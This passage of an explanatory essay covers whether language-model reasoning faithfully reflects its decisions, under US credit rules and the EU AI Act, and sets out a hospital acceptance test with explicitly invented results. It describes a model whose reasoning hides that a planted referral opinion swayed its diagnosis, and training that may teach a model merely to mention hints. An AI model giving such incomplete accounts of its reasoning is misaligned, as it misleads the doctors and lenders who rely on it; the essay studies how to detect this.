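For credit scores, the CFPB describes a way to find the principal reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants at or just above the passing score. Suppose those averages are 40 points for payment history, 30 for debt and 20 for length of employment, and the applicant has 15, 22 and 18. The shortfalls are 25, 8 and 2, so payment history is the main reason.

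A language model that reads the whole file assigns no such points. The lender would have to change one factor at a time and measure how often the decision changes, as Bürger and colleagues did with thyroid records. The CFPB accepts other methods for scoring systems if they give substantially similar results, but it isn't obvious how a lender would show this for a model that doesn't use points.

A simpler approach is to let a scorecard make the decision and have the language model write the letter from the factors the scorecard recorded. If the letter accurately reports the scorecard's principal factors, it gives the actual reasons for the decision, and the lender can check it automatically. If a loan officer makes the decision instead, the reasons must relate to what the officer actually reviewed. If the officer confirms the model's refusals without opening the files, the reasons would presumably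 have to come from the model.

CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when they use AI. CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the duty still applies because it comes from Regulation B. CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. The three changes listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* do not affect this duty, since they concern unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programs.

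### The European right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

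Article 86 requires faithfulness less explicitly than Regulation B, because it doesn't refer to factors "actually considered". Still, it is hard to see how a reason that played no part in a decision could be one of the decision's main elements. A lender would be safer assuming its explanation has to be faithful.

The right's effective date is unclear. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the uses listed in Annex III, the only ones Article 86 covers, those rules apply from December 2, 2027. The EU did not postpone Article 86 itself, so the right already exists on paper, but it depends on a classification that doesn't yet apply.

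Older systems may remain exempt for longer. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which changed the dates, the Act applies to high-risk systems placed on the market before the classification rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, the exemption for older systems also covers Article 86. A lender that keeps retraining its model would need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change.

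Annex III includes the administration of justice and, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), credit assessment. AI in medical devices falls under a different annex, with a deadline of August 2, 2028, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. A diagnostic model would therefore come under Article 86 only if Annex III also listed its use. Article 86 probably wouldn't cover a law firm's research assistant, because a research memo isn't a decision with legal effects. The lawyer must still be able to confirm that each cited case exists, supports the point and applies to the client's facts, which requires groundedness and validity.

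### Whether reasoning makes people accept wrong answers

Having a professional review the reasoning is a safeguard only if they notice when it is wrong. People tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, which FDA calls automation bias. They may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. FDA adds that the bias grows when there is little time, and cites a 2004 paper on time-critical decision support. That paper predates language models that write out their reasoning, so it can't show whether a fluent chain of thought makes doctors more careful or more trusting. A hospital can test this with its own doctors before it accepts a model.

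Suppose 20 doctors each read 40 cases along with the model's answers, half of them right and half wrong. The wrong answers should be the model's own mistakes, with the reasoning it originally wrote. Each doctor sees the reasoning for half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. The hospital varies which half, so that every case appears both with and without the reasoning. That gives 200 readings for each combination of right or wrong answer, with or without reasoning. The results might look like this.

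| | Answer only | Answer with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 42% |

In these invented results, the reasoning made doctors more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted right answers 50 points more often than wrong ones without the reasoning, and 48 points more often with it. The readings share doctors and cases, so they aren't independent, and the analysis has to allow for that. If they were all independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-point rise in wrong answers accepted would run from about 3 to 21 points.

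If the model is right 90 percent of the time in practice, the reasoning leads doctors to accept 9 more right answers and about 1 more wrong one in every 100 cases. That trade could be good for minor complaints but bad if the wrong answers include missed embolisms. The experiment may also understate the danger, since doctors who often see wrong answers are likely to become more suspicious than they would be in the clinic.

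The same experiment can show whether faithfulness helps the reader. When the referring doctor's opinion misled the model, some doctors would see the original reasoning and others would see a version that also discloses the opinion's influence. If the second group accepts fewer wrong answers, disclosure protects patients.

### An acceptance test for one clinical model

For example, a hospital might be deciding whether to use a model in its chest clinic, where doctors have time to review what they read. The model reads referral letters and patient records and suggests a ranked list of diagnoses. Its developer trained it with an outcome reward and a process reward from a judge that compared each reasoning step with the record.

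The hospital sets its limits before it sees any results. It collects 600 past cases, one per patient, in which later tests settled the diagnosis. The developer has never had access to these cases, so it could not have used them to train the model, compute rewards or choose which version to submit. The results below are invented. The fifth column gives the highest true failure rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence, and the model passes only if this figure is below the limit.

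| Property | What counts as a failure | Limit | Failures | Highest plausible rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | First diagnosis is wrong | 15% | 66 of 600 | 13.3% | Pass |
| Validity | A serious false claim, bad inference or missing safety check | 5% | 6 of 300 | 3.9% | Pass |
| Groundedness | A claim that neither the record nor a cited source supports | 5% | 8 of 300 | 4.8% | Pass |
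| Faithfulness | A planted opinion changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't acknowledge it | 1% | 18 of 300 | 8.8% | Fail |

Another hospital might set different limits. Any hospital should also set a separate limit for dangerous misses, because overall accuracy can be high even when the model misses many of the dangerous cases. If only 40 of the 600 patients had an embolism and the model caught all 40, its true miss rate for embolisms could still be as high as 7 percent.

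Doctors, rather than the judge that gave the rewards, grade validity and groundedness. Two doctors read each response separately, and a third settles any disagreements. These are likely to be common, since doctors disagreed on about one step in seven in *MedPRMBench*. The doctors need a written definition of a serious error before they start.

To test faithfulness, the hospital removes any suggested diagnosis from 300 referral letters and adds a sentence saying that the referring doctor suspects a specific wrong diagnosis. The model switches to that diagnosis in 45 cases. Its reasoning cites the doctor's opinion in 27 of them and omits it in the other 18. The hospital also runs the model on the letters without the added sentence, to check how many such switches happen by chance.

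### How many cases are enough

A model that never fails the test can still have a failure rate above zero. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If the hospital finds no unacknowledged influence in 300 cases, the true rate could still be about 1 percent. With no failures in n cases, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3/n. To keep that limit below 1 percent, the hospital needs 473 cases if it finds one failure and 628 if it finds two. It has to fix the number of cases in advance, because adding cases after a bad result until the figure looks acceptable invalidates the confidence level. The cases also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 records give 300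 responses, but they are closer to 30 independent cases than to 300.

The 1 percent refers to all cases, including those in which the opinion had no effect. A doctor may care more about how often the reasoning omits an influence when there is one. Here the opinion changed only 45 answers. Even if the reasoning had mentioned the opinion in all 45, it could still be omitting as many as 6.4 percent of such influences. To bring that figure down to 1 percent, the hospital would need about 300 changed answers, which at this rate means 2,000 cases.

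The test also covers only one kind of influence, so the hospital should add a second test that works differently, such as comparing the model's answers when it is told the patient's sex and when it isn't. It is essential to add this test if the developer rewarded the model for acknowledging hints.

The model has to pass every test, so high accuracy can't make up for hidden influences. A model whose true failure rate is at or above any one limit therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of being accepted. Repeated attempts weaken that protection. If a developer submits five versions whose true failure rates are exactly at one limit, and the hospital tests each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes that test can reach 23 percent. Reusing the same cases is worse, because the developer can learn from the earlier failures.

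### When the answers pass and faithfulness fails

The chest-clinic model gives good answers and well-supported reasons, but it sometimes follows the referring doctor and its reasons don't mention this. The hospital can still use the model as a source of suggestions if doctors confirm each diagnosis with a scan or another test before treatment. The screen should then show the findings and guideline passages for the doctor to check, under a label such as "evidence for this diagnosis" rather than "how the model decided". Staff shouldn't assume the referral had no influence just because the reasons don't mention it.

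The hospital can also remove the influence by withholding the referring doctor's opinion until the model has answered. That may make the model somewhat less accurate, because referring doctors are often right, so the hospital would have to repeat the accuracy test. Or it can run the model twice, with and without the opinion, and tell the doctor using the model when the two answers differ. A message such as "without the referral diagnosis, the model suggests pneumonia" gives that doctor the missing information even if the chain of thought omits it. Running the model twice takes about twice the computation and works only for influences the hospital already knows about. Because single answers vary by chance, important cases may need several runs with the opinion and several without it.

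Training the model to mention referrals is the least reliable remedy, because it may teach the model only to mention them. After any retraining, the hospital needs to test the model on new cases and use at least one faithfulness test that the developer didn't use.

The hospital should reject the model if the reasoning would be the only safeguard, for instance if doctors had to act before they could check the diagnosis. A lender whose model fails in the same way shouldn't copy reasons for denying a loan from the chain of thought. The lender can still use the model to summarise documents for an officer who reads the file and decides, or to write letters from the factors recorded by a scorecard.
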